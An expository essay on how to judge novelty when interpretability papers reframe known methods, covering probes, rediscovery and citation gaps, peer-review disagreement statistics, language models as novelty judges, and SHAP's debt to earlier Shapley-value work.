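# Judging novelty when interpretability papers give existing methods new concepts

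## What can be new in a paper that uses a known method

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following and almost never know them, so interpretability researchers try to work the rules out by examining the trained network. By mid-2024 they had used sparse autoencoders (small auxiliary networks that split a model's internal state into simpler parts) to extract recognisable features from language models with billions of parameters. Some readers saw this as a new way to look inside the models, while others saw it as dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s, applied to new data.

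Both descriptions are accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits sparse autoencoders with feature extraction at that scale and also traces the method directly to sparse coding research going back to 1996. The two groups of readers disagree about which of these facts should decide whether to call the work "new". Many of the best-known interpretability papers have prompted the same disagreement because researchers so often reframe a known method or finding by describing it under a new concept, sometimes without knowing about the older version.

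### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of short pieces, passing each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece. In a real model this list has thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the activation for the last word of a sentence at some layer is (2, 0, 1). These three numbers specify a point in space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers treat activations as vectors and talk about their lengths, their directions and the distances between them.

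Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this layer carries information about a sentence's language, and runs four labelled sentences through the model. The two French sentences give the activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and the two English ones give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such examples. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 3, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 6.5, the French sentences score 8 and 16 and the English ones score 2 and 0, so the probe separates them. The new sentence, with activation (2, 0, 1), scores 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, just above the threshold, so the probe labels it French.

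The weights are also a list of three numbers, so they define a direction too, and an activation scores higher the further it extends along that direction. This is what researchers mean when they say that a direction "represents" a concept. In this toy layer, (3, −1, 1) is the direction for French. The general idea that networks store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses.

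Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, mostly through research on language. Researchers used them to find out whether a layer's activations held syntactic categories, semantic roles (who did what to whom) or the length of a sentence. Their well-known limit is that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes pick up correlations, not causal variables. In the example above, the French sentences might have been longer than the English ones, and the probe would then be detecting length instead of language.

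### Method, finding and concept

In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman studied a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state forward from each word to the next. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, to follow how those states changed over the course of a sentence. Karl Pearson had published the technique in 1901, but its age has no bearing on whether Elman learned something new about networks.

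Elman's paper is an example of finding novelty, which means a new fact obtained with an old or new procedure. Some findings need hardly any procedure. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. The existence of these neurons, which nobody had deliberately built in, was a new fact.

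A paper has method novelty when it introduces a new procedure. In 2019 Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of trained probes to automatically identify individual neurons that had learned a concept. Probes were already familiar by then, so the new part was the step added after training them. Most new methods in interpretability similarly add a step to a known one, and method novelty comes in degrees. Making an old algorithm run on a model a thousand times larger may take serious engineering, and readers disagree in good faith about whether to count that as a new method.

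The difficult case is conceptual novelty, where a new way of describing something changes what people predict or try. For example, the Circuits programme of Chris Olah and colleagues, from 2020, framed a neural network as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. This framing included no procedure or measurement, but researchers used it to decide what to look for in language models, where they described induction heads (components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text) and a circuit that determines which person's name should complete a sentence.

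Nobody can say for certain whether the framing caused those discoveries, because we can't observe what researchers would have done without it. This is a persistent problem in judging conceptual novelty, and the evidence also takes years to appear. Fashion makes that evidence harder to interpret, since a catchy term from a prominent laboratory will change what people try whether or not the term is any good. The part of the definition about prediction is stricter. If a reader can replace the new term with the old one throughout a paper without changing what they expect from any experiment, the paper has only relabeled an existing concept.

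Any combination of a paper's method, finding and concept can be new, and many arguments about novelty come from treating the three as one. A critic who says "This is just principal component analysis" is denying that the method is new. If the authors respond by pointing to their surprising results, they are defending the finding, so the two sides can argue for a long time without addressing the same claim.

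### Four things "this is not new" can mean

The complaint is also ambiguous. In its strongest form, it means that the new method and the old one are the same computation. Suppose a second researcher, who has never heard of probes, classifies sentences by nearest average. The researcher computes the mean activation of the French examples and the mean of the English ones, then gives a new sentence the label of the closer mean. If the French mean is (4, 1, 1) and the English mean is (1, 2, 0), a new activation of (2, 0, 1) is at a squared distance of 5 from the French mean and 6 from the English one, so the sentence is labeled French.

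The agreement with the probe is no accident. Write *a* for the French mean, *b* for the English mean and *h* for the new activation. Then *h* is closer to *a* when

|*h* − *a*|² < |*h* − *b*|².

Multiplying out both sides, the |*h*|² terms cancel and what remains is

(*a* − *b*) · *h* > (|*a*|² − |*b*|²) / 2,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding them up. With these numbers *a* − *b* is (3, −1, 1), and the right-hand side is (18 − 5) / 2 = 6.5. Those are the weights and the threshold of the probe. One researcher speaks of a direction for French and the other of distances to a typical French sentence, and they will agree on every sentence anyone ever gives them. It follows that their agreement is worth nothing as evidence. If the two published separately and a third person cited both as independent support for the same claim, that person would be counting one result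 twice.

A weaker complaint is that the new method is a special case of an old one, or a generalization of it. For example, a linear probe can have any weights. Researchers often choose them by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and this usually gives weights other than *a* − *b*. Subtracting one mean from the other (the "difference in means") is therefore just one way to choose a linear probe's weights. A critic who says that a paper on difference in means uses a linear probe is correct, but the paper may still report something worth knowing, for instance that this method does as well as others that need more computation. When the new method is the more general of the two, the question is whether the extra generality makes a difference in the experiments.

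A paper can also take up an old question by a different route. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish concept-based work from reverse engineering. In concept-based work, such as probing, a researcher starts from a concept such as French and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher first breaks the network into parts and then asks what each part does, which is how people use sparse autoencoders. Both routes may end at a direction for French. They share almost no steps and could easily have ended at different directions, so their agreement is evidence for that direction. The older work then provides a baseline, meaning an older or simpler method run on the same task for comparison. If a probe already finds the direction with forty labelled sentences, a method that needs a billion activations should offer something the probe does not.

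The weakest connection a paper can have to earlier work is a loose resemblance. Barez and colleagues word strong and weak connections differently. They write that sparse autoencoders are "built directly on" sparse coding, but that the search for circuits in large language models only "resonates" with work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata (simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them) from recurrent networks. Debates over whether a model's attention patterns explain its output "echo" earlier ones over saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. An echo is a good reason to read the older debate, but not to think that anyone could have derived the newer result from it.

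### Rediscovery and forgotten sources

Repetition of this sort is common across the sciences, and sociologists studied it long before interpretability research existed. Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make independently, whether in the same month or decades apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. Merton defends the view that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Interpretability fits that description fairly well, because its tools are mostly linear algebra that every researcher learns as a student, and many people are applying them to similar models at the same time.

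Rediscovery, in this sense, means reaching a known result without knowing about the earlier work, and it can be painful for a scientist to learn that this has happened. Merton dwells on the word "only" in the phrase "only a rediscovery". He also observes that when a biographer writes that a scientist cared little about priority, a dispute over priority tends to appear a few pages later. For example, the surgeon Harvey Cushing described his fellow surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority. About twenty pages after quoting that remark, the same book includes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by about six years. Heated arguments about who was first are normal in science, and their intensity is weak evidence of who is right.

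The argument that repeated discovery need not be wasteful is more useful here. If a published result goes unnoticed, the effect on the science as a whole is much the same as if nobody had found it. A second discovery gives the result another chance to be noticed. It also helps to confirm that the result is true, although Merton adds that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently. This argument applies to hard problems, where nobody knows how many attempts a solution will take. Merton concedes that duplicated effort on routine problems may well be wasted. A second discovery must also be independent to help confirm the first. An author who has read an older paper and reframes it does not confirm its conclusion by repeating it, and neither does an author who runs the same computation on the same data, as the two French classifiers show.

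The history of the idea of multiples is itself a cautionary example. Merton counted Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who had come upon it, and Francis Bacon had set down some of its ingredients 350 years before Merton wrote. Yet the idea had hardly developed, "as though it were permanently condemned to repetition without extension". The main loss was that each author started again from the beginning, and who got credit mattered less.

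A missing citation does not always mean that the authors were unaware of the source. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton describes "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea, method or finding becomes so widely known that people stop naming its source. For example, a paper can use principal component analysis today without citing Pearson, and readers will not accuse its authors of theft. Calhoun (2010), in *Robert K. Merton*, observes that much of Merton's own work also passed into the everyday practice of sociology without continuing attribution.

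Merton thinks many of these omissions are harmless because the reference, though tacit, is evident to "knowing peers". This holds within a community whose members had the same training, but not when a paper is read outside it. Papers on the insides of language models are read in at least two communities, one that grew out of AI safety and one out of computational linguistics, and readers in one can miss a debt that is obvious to readers in the other. The result is a citation gap, which means that closely related earlier work is missing from a paper's references or from what a whole community reads.

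Such a gap does two kinds of damage, matching the two functions that Merton assigns to citations. A citation has a symbolic function because it gives the earlier author recognition, the main reward in science. It also has a practical function, since it directs readers to work they may not know, where they can check a claim and find material that the citing author left out. Public disputes about novelty are mostly about recognition, but the practical loss is usually worse for someone who means to rely on a method, because the older literature documents the method's known failures. For example, a reader who meets the French direction under a new name, with no pointer to the research on probes, has no particular reason to wonder about sentence length.

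### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have long had names for two mistakes about labels. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) defines the jingle fallacy as assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy as assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Wikipedia traces the first term to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927. Kelley complained that educators treated "intelligence" and "achievement" as distinct quantities although the measurements overlapped heavily.

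Interpretability has both jingles and jangles. "Feature" is a jingle: in work on feature attribution it usually means one of the model's inputs, such as a patient's age, while in work on sparse autoencoders it means a direction in the activations. "Mechanistic interpretability" is another jingle. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that people use the term inconsistently, and they reserve it for research into the mechanisms by which networks generalise. Barez and colleagues extend it to work from the 1980s, decades before anyone used the phrase. The claim that mechanistic interpretability is a young field may therefore be true on one usage and false on the other. The nearest-average classifier and the probe with weights (3, −1, 1) would be a jangle if their two inventors never discussed their work with each other.

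The psychologist Jack Block, quoted by Improbable Research, held that the two fallacies waste scientific time and keep people from recognising correspondences that could help to build cumulative knowledge. This is compatible with Merton's view that redundancy has value. A second discovery confirms the first only if somebody notices that they are the same, and a new name makes that less likely. Rediscovery under new vocabulary may therefore leave a field with two thin literatures instead of one solid one.

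### Four questions for the cases

A paper can be old in one respect and new in another, so a single verdict of "novel" or "not novel" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. Asking four narrower questions is more informative.

1. **Is the operation the same once the notation is aligned?** This is the exercise with the two French classifiers: write both methods in the same symbols and see what cancels. It is often a matter of a few lines of algebra, and it sorts a true identity from a special case or a mere likeness.

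2. **What does the new concept predict or permit that the old one did not?** A good answer names an experiment that someone ran, or could run, because of the new description. That the new description feels illuminating is not yet an answer.

3. **Did the authors run the older method as a baseline?** If the two operations are identical there is nothing to compare. In every other case a claim of improvement needs the comparison, on the same task, with the older method set up by someone who wanted it to do well.

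4. **Do the authors cite the older work and describe it correctly?** These can come apart. A reference in a string of ten satisfies the letter of the rule and tells the reader nothing, and a paper may cite its predecessor prominently while misstating what the predecessor did. The question leaves motive aside on purpose: ignorance, obliteration by incorporation and plagiarism all leave the same blank in a list of references, and an outsider can seldom tell which of them produced it.

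## How peer reviewers judge novelty and how often they disagree

Conference reviewers have a few weeks to read a stack of papers and fill in a form for each, which makes it hard to ask all four of those questions about every submission. Their judgments therefore depend a good deal on the written criteria and on how each reviewer interprets them.

### What venues ask for

NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the best-known machine-learning conferences, both officially allow a paper to count as novel for its findings even if its method is not new. NeurIPS reviewers rate originality alongside quality, clarity and significance. Under the 2025 NeurIPS guidelines, a new combination of known techniques or new insight into an existing method can count as original, and an entirely new method is explicitly not required. ICLR reviewers decide whether a paper contributes new and valuable knowledge to the community,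 and the paper does not need state-of-the-art results.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, warns reviewers in its guidelines against "lazy thinking" objections. One is the unsupported complaint that the results are not novel; a reviewer who believes this should supply references. Another is that the method is too simple.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) explicitly does not require methods to be novel. Its reviewers judge whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. An author who claims to be the first to do something must still support that claim.

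Under these written rules, a paper that renames the difference in means and reports a surprising result could pass at any of the four, depending on who reviews it.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 papers and each call 60% of them novel. They agree on 150 papers, or 75%.

| | Second reviewer: novel | Second reviewer: not novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: novel** | 95 | 25 | 120 |
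| **First reviewer: not novel** | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

That sounds respectable until one asks how often they would agree without opening the papers. If each said "novel" at random 60% of the time, both would say it for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of papers, and both would say "not novel" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They would agree on 52% by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered:

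κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two reviewers were a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If both reviewers had called 80% of the papers novel, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.22.

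NeurIPS has twice measured the consistency of its decisions. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One accepted 44 papers and the other 43, with only 22 in common, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and concluded that the process had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

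The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, again with a tenth of the submissions, though there were many more submissions by then. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that rerunning the process would change about half the list of accepted papers.

These figures describe decisions to accept or reject, though people often cite them in arguments about novelty. A committee can split over a flawed proof or a missing experiment while agreeing that the idea is new. To find out how reviewers judged novelty, one has to read the reviews.

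### Reviewers of the same paper

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) draws on the public reviews of ICLR 2025 submissions. The researchers ranked submissions by how heavily their reviews used words such as "novel", "incremental" and "prior work", took the top 200 and discarded 18 in which the words referred to something else, leaving 182. This sample is not typical of ICLR submissions, because all the papers had reviews that discussed novelty unusually often, and ICLR accepted only 50 of them.

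Afzal and colleagues compared novelty assessments from human reviewers of the same paper and found that their conclusions agreed in 62.8% of comparisons and their reasoning in 65.1%. They also tested an automated system that retrieves related papers, compares them with the submission and writes a short assessment of its novelty. By the same measures, the system's conclusions matched the human assessments in 75.3% of comparisons and its reasoning in 86.5%.

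We can't safely infer that the system judges novelty better than people do, because the same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the system's assessments, tidied the human comments into comparable paragraphs and scored how well the two matched. Afzal and colleagues also designed the system's instructions by studying the same 182 papers. They suggest another explanation, that a system which always covers method, application and earlier work will overlap partly with every reviewer, including reviewers who contradict each other.

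The figures for human reviewers are more useful here, and they are low. If reviewers answered only yes or no and split 60 to 40, as in the example above, agreement on 62.8% of conclusions would give a kappa of about 0.23. The real split may be different. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary submissions, because the sample consists of papers whose novelty people argued about.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. Half the reviewers of one submission considered the method and the other half considered the application, and they reached opposite conclusions. This is the confusion between kinds of novelty described in the previous section. Reviewers also disagree because some know more of the field's history. For a paper on protein design, some reviewers recognised the recombination techniques from earlier work, while others credited them to the paper's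 authors. One reference would have settled that disagreement, but about a fifth of the human assessments engaged with no earlier work, and most of the rest engaged with only one or two papers.

### Why "novel" is the easier verdict to support

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to check reviewers' statements about novelty against the literature. PRISM is a benchmark of 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 for comparing human reviews with reviews by language models. A language model extracts every sentence in which a reviewer says that the paper is or is not new. A program then searches the Semantic Scholar database for related papers that came out no later than the year of submission. The model scores each statement against the papers found, from −2 (unsupported) to +2 (supported), and the statement's final score is the average over the three most relevant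 papers.

Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of these assertions, compared with 83% for an automated reviewer called SEA and 41% for another called DeepReview. The human figure is a percentage of assertions, not papers. It is also rough, because researchers who audited the extraction step found that only 42% of the extracted sentences were valid novelty claims.

Claims that a paper was novel were better supported than claims that it was not, for both human and automated reviewers. Phan and colleagues attribute this to how the check works. It counts a claim of novelty as supported whenever the search finds nothing close to the paper, but it fully supports a claim that the paper is not novel only if the search finds the specific earlier paper that anticipated it. When the search misses that earlier paper, the check therefore favors reviewers who called the work novel over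 those who said it was not.

In the audit, the search recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers cited, and the auditors judged the evidence sufficient for only 17% of assertions. As a result, in one of PRISM's own worked examples, two opposing assertions about a paper's novelty received the same score. The paper, which NeurIPS had selected for an oral presentation, adjusts how a model that handles both images and text distributes its attention. One reviewer called it incremental because the techniques were "already well-known", while another praised its "novel and effective perspective". Both assertions lost points against the same irrelevant paper on image fusion and gained them against two others. A third reviewer's assertion, that the approach was novel although similar ideas existed, got full marks.

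PRISM builds its search queries from the submission's own description of its task and the names of its contributions, so it can miss earlier work on a method that has been renamed. Suppose the inventor of the nearest-average classifier from the previous section submits it as "prototype reading". The queries will contain the word "prototype" and return papers about prototypes, but they may miss research on linear probes, which describes the same computation. If they do, a reviewer who calls the method new will look well supported, and one who correctly objects that it is a linear probe will seem to have invented the objection. This can happen without the author intending it. Human reviewers who search for a paper's key terms will have the same difficulty, and so will an honest author checking whether someone has already had the idea.

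*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test. The study used a language model to rewrite each of 100 ICML 2026 spotlight papers as a research proposal, with four degrees of disguise. The lightest only changed "we did" to "we will". The second paraphrased everything, the third changed the motivation and removed the method's name, and the fourth started from a different theoretical position. The study then put the original paper in a pool of up to 20 candidates and tested whether various automatic novelty checks detected that the proposal was a copy.

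A check based on shared keywords caught 90 of the 100 lightly reworded copies but none of the paraphrased, reframed or restructured ones. Most of the checks that used a language model to compare the texts caught more than 90 out of 100 at every level of disguise. Changing the vocabulary therefore does little to hide the resemblance when the older paper is available for comparison.

That result needs two qualifications. First, a check can catch every copy by rejecting everything, and one came close to doing so. It rejected all 380 disguised proposals in the main comparison, and still rejected 359 of them after Liu and colleagues removed the originals from the pool. The best checks were more selective. ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built to compare proposals with earlier papers one claim at a time, caught 367 of the 380 and rejected only 18 once the originals were gone. Second, and more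 important for renaming, each check received a short list that always included the right paper, whereas a real reviewer has to find that paper among millions.

Citations normally help reviewers find earlier work. When Afzal and colleagues had their system ignore a submission's references and use keyword searches alone, its ten highest-ranked papers overlapped by only 32% with those from the full procedure. If a paper uses new vocabulary and also doesn't cite the older work, neither keywords nor references will lead reviewers to it.

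### What reviewers mean when they dispute novelty

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, by Miri Liu and ChengXiang Zhai (2026), mainly tests whether automatic novelty scores move in the right direction when the pool of earlier work changes. For example, a paper's score should fall when a copy of the paper enters the pool. To see whether the results carried over to real cases, Liu and Zhai searched the reviews of 8,294 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 for sentences in which a reviewer used a specific earlier work against a paper's novelty. This gave them 563 pairs of a submission and an earlier paper.

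In 353 of the pairs, or 63%, the submission had not cited the earlier paper that a reviewer said anticipated it. This does not mean that most submissions have citation gaps, since reviewers are surely more inclined to complain about an uncited predecessor.

Liu and Zhai could score 197 of the pairs with three automatic measures, and all three did badly. One measures novelty as a paper's distance from the most similar earlier paper in a pool. Adding the paper the reviewer named to the pool lowered this score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score did not change because another paper was already closer. The reviewer's choice typically ranked eighth in similarity, so reviewers evidently do not just pick the paper with the most similar wording.

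The language model that extracted the disputes also sorted them into types. A dispute is a "duplicate" if the reviewer says someone has already done the same thing, "substantial overlap" if the reviewer says the core contribution largely coincides with earlier work, and "incremental" if the reviewer says the paper makes a minor change to earlier work. These types correspond loosely to the strengths of the "this is not new" complaint described in the previous section.

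People apply these labels inconsistently. For their later study, Liu and colleagues had two annotators label 100 disputes that a language model had extracted in much the same way. The labels included a new type, "framing", for a reviewer who contests how the authors describe their novelty rather than the contribution itself. This is close to what a critic of reframing usually has in mind. The annotators agreed on the type for 52 of the 100 disputes (kappa 0.40), and Liu and colleagues dropped the type labels from the analysis. The annotators agreed more often, on 81 of the 100 (kappa 0.62), about whether the reviewer was disputing novelty at all.

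A third annotator then broke the ties, and by majority vote 59 of the 100 were genuine disputes. Liu and Zhai used a language model to audit their own collection, and it accepted 90% of a sample of 50. The two collections are not identical, but the gap between 59% and 90% is wide enough to cast doubt on any count of dispute types that relies on a model's labels.

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) sorts the objections another way, by whether each earlier work that a reviewer raises shares the submission's research problem, method or key findings. The last two categories match method novelty and finding novelty. There is no category for conceptual novelty, so an objection that a paper merely renames a known idea would have to go under one of the three.

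ICLR accepted 62 of the 160 disputed submissions that Liu and colleagues used in their tests. But when reviewers agree that a paper lacks novelty, it almost never gets in. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to score technical and empirical "novelty and significance" separately. Among papers whose reviewers gave similar scores, Liu and Zhai took the 100 with the highest technical scores and the 100 with the lowest. ICLR had accepted 88 of the high-scoring papers and rejected 99 of the low-scoring ones.

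This could mean that novelty decides acceptance, or that reviewers who like a paper also call it novel. One clue comes from one of the automatic measures, in which a language model reads the title and abstract together with a summary of related papers. Its ratings followed the reviewers' technical scores fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69. When Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's summary of related work with one belonging to another paper, the correlation was 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The model was matching the reviewers' "novelty" scores without using the earlier literature, presumably by recognising abstracts that sounded like good papers. The reviewers may well have compared the submissions with earlier work more carefully, but we can't tell from their scores.

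### Language models as judges of novelty

Many researchers now ask a language model whether an idea is new, often to filter ideas that another model has generated. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) tests how stable those verdicts are. The study deliberately made the task easy by using clear cases from ICLR 2026. It selected accepted papers near the top of their subject area whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and rejected papers near the bottom whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. Six language models judged the ideas, either one at a time or in pairs. A second version of the test replaced the rejected papers with ideas generated by an older model.

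With the standard instructions, the best of the six models scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance over the two classes, when judging the human papers one at a time. The worst scored about 61. Small changes in wording had large effects on the results. One prompt told the model that conference reviewers had found one idea in a pair novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. Switching between these prompts changed Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on pairs of human papers by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7. On pairs that included generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was the less steady of the two, changing its verdict on 55.8% of them.

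This kind of instability is evidence of error even if the labels are wrong, because when a judge gives two different answers about the same pair, at least one is wrong.

Access to the literature helped some models judge novelty but made others worse at it. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieved papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the model had rated an idea combining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had. After it was given one paper on each concept, it rated the idea as not novel and described it as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, a model that had correctly described an idea as a composition of known parts changed its rating to novel because none of the retrieved papers contained the whole idea. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could search the web without limit but did no better than the best older model without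 search.

The first of those mistakes also comes up in arguments about reframing. A reviewer who finds earlier work behind each part of a paper has not shown that anyone had already combined the parts. The second mistake is to treat the combination as an achievement because no earlier paper contains it. Searching further will not resolve either case, because reviewers lack a standard for how much a combination has to add.

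These weaknesses also affect human reviewing, since some reviewers use the same models. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that language models assisted with 17 to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that overlap between criticisms in ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. If shared use of language models explains part of that rise, future studies may find that reviewers agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. Two reviewers who repeat the same model's opinion are like the two French classifiers, whose agreement added no information.

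### What carries over to interpretability

None of these studies reports results for interpretability papers alone. Sternlicht and colleagues match their pairs by ICLR subject area but pool the results across areas, and the other samples also mix interpretability with the rest of machine learning. No one has measured how often reviewers disagree about the novelty of an interpretability paper, and there is no evidence on whether papers that reframe existing methods fare better or worse in review than papers that keep the old names.

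It is also unclear whether reviewers in interpretability disagree more or less often than average. The field has readers from two communities with different reading lists, which should increase disagreement of the protein-design kind. But it is also fairly small, and its specialists may recognise an old method faster than reviewers elsewhere. Several of its most influential papers appeared on a laboratory's own website and never went through conference review. Later sections quote public reviews of the SHAP paper and of papers on steering, which show what particular reviewers objected to but can't be used to estimate how often reviewers disagree.

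A reviewer's claim that an interpretability paper is not novel is weak evidence if the reviewer cites no earlier work. A claim that the paper is novel is also weak evidence if the reviewer searched only for the paper's own terms. An objection that names an earlier paper is much stronger evidence, whoever makes it, because any reader can compare the two methods.

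## SHAP: six explanation methods brought under one definition

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know how much income, age and existing debt each contributed to the decision. Feature attribution methods assign each input a number for its contribution, and by 2017 researchers had published many of them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six of them share one form, and argued that only one solution of that form meets three reasonable conditions. They called this solution SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". It was the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 and other researchers had already used to explain predictions.

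The paper openly presents existing methods within a new framework and supports that framework with a theorem, so we can say fairly precisely what was new.

### How the Shapley value divides a payoff

Shapley wanted a fair way to divide what a group earns when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. In feature attribution, the members are the model's input features and the earnings are its output. Suppose the output is 0 with no features, 10 with only the first, 20 with only the second and 50 with both. How much each feature adds to the output depends on which one is included first.

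| Order of arrival | First feature adds | Second feature adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 10 | 40 |
| Second, then first | 30 | 20 |
| **Average** | **20** | **30** |

The Shapley values are the averages over all orders, here 20 and 30, and they add up to 50. For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

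where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features and *v*(*S*) is the payoff when only the features in *S* are present. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. With two features, it is always 1/2.

In game theory the value function *v* is given, but someone explaining a model has to choose it, because most models can't run with an input missing. To find the payoff for income alone, they could fill in age and debt with values from other applicants and average the outputs, fill them in from a single reference applicant, or retrain the model on income alone. Different choices lead to different Shapley values, and most later criticism of SHAP is about these choices.

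### Shapley explanations before SHAP

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to statistical work by Kruskal (1987) and by Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), which divided a regression model's overall fit among its predictors.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the Shapley value to explain single predictions of any classifier. They started from a flaw in methods that hide one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two binary inputs is 1, and both are 1. Hiding either input leaves the output at 1, so these methods give neither input any importance. The Shapley value avoids this mistake by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be revealed. With both inputs unknown,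 the expected output is 3/4. Revealing either one raises it to 1, so each input gets half of the 1/4 increase.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that the contributions they assigned to features were Shapley values, and they stated Shapley's uniqueness theorem. Because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, they also gave a way to estimate each contribution by averaging the difference the feature makes over many random draws of a feature order and a data point. In the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value.

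In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measured influence by replacing inputs with random values, and combined the effects of different sets of inputs with the Shapley value. They justified this with a theorem that Peyton Young had proved in 1985. It establishes that the Shapley value is the only rule with three properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
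- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- **Monotonicity:** if a feature adds at least as much in one game as in another, whichever features are already present, its share is at least as large.

The quantity, a practical way to estimate it and a uniqueness theorem had therefore all been published before SHAP. Apart from notation, SHAP and the 2010 method apply the same formula and differ only in *v*. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over all possible values of the unknown features with equal weight. SHAP defines *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output over the data it is used on, given the known values. Lundberg and Lee point out that the older sampling methods estimate SHAP values directly if the features are independent.

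### What Lundberg and Lee added

The form shared by the six methods is

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ*ₘzₘ*,

where each *z* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. This is not very demanding, since it fits any method whose numbers should add up to roughly the model's output. Counting six methods also overstates how much the paper joined together. Three of them were Shapley methods already, including those of Datta and colleagues and of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass a network's output back through its layers to the inputs, and other researchers had already noted that the second is equivalent to a special case of the first. The remaining method, LIME, hides random parts of an input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. The new connection was between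 three groups: the Shapley methods, the DeepLIFT family and LIME.

The connection mattered because Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: local accuracy (the values add up to the output), missingness (an absent feature gets 0) and consistency (essentially Young's monotonicity). They acknowledge that this was already known for the Shapley methods, but it was new for LIME and DeepLIFT, which gave different values and therefore had to violate local accuracy or consistency.

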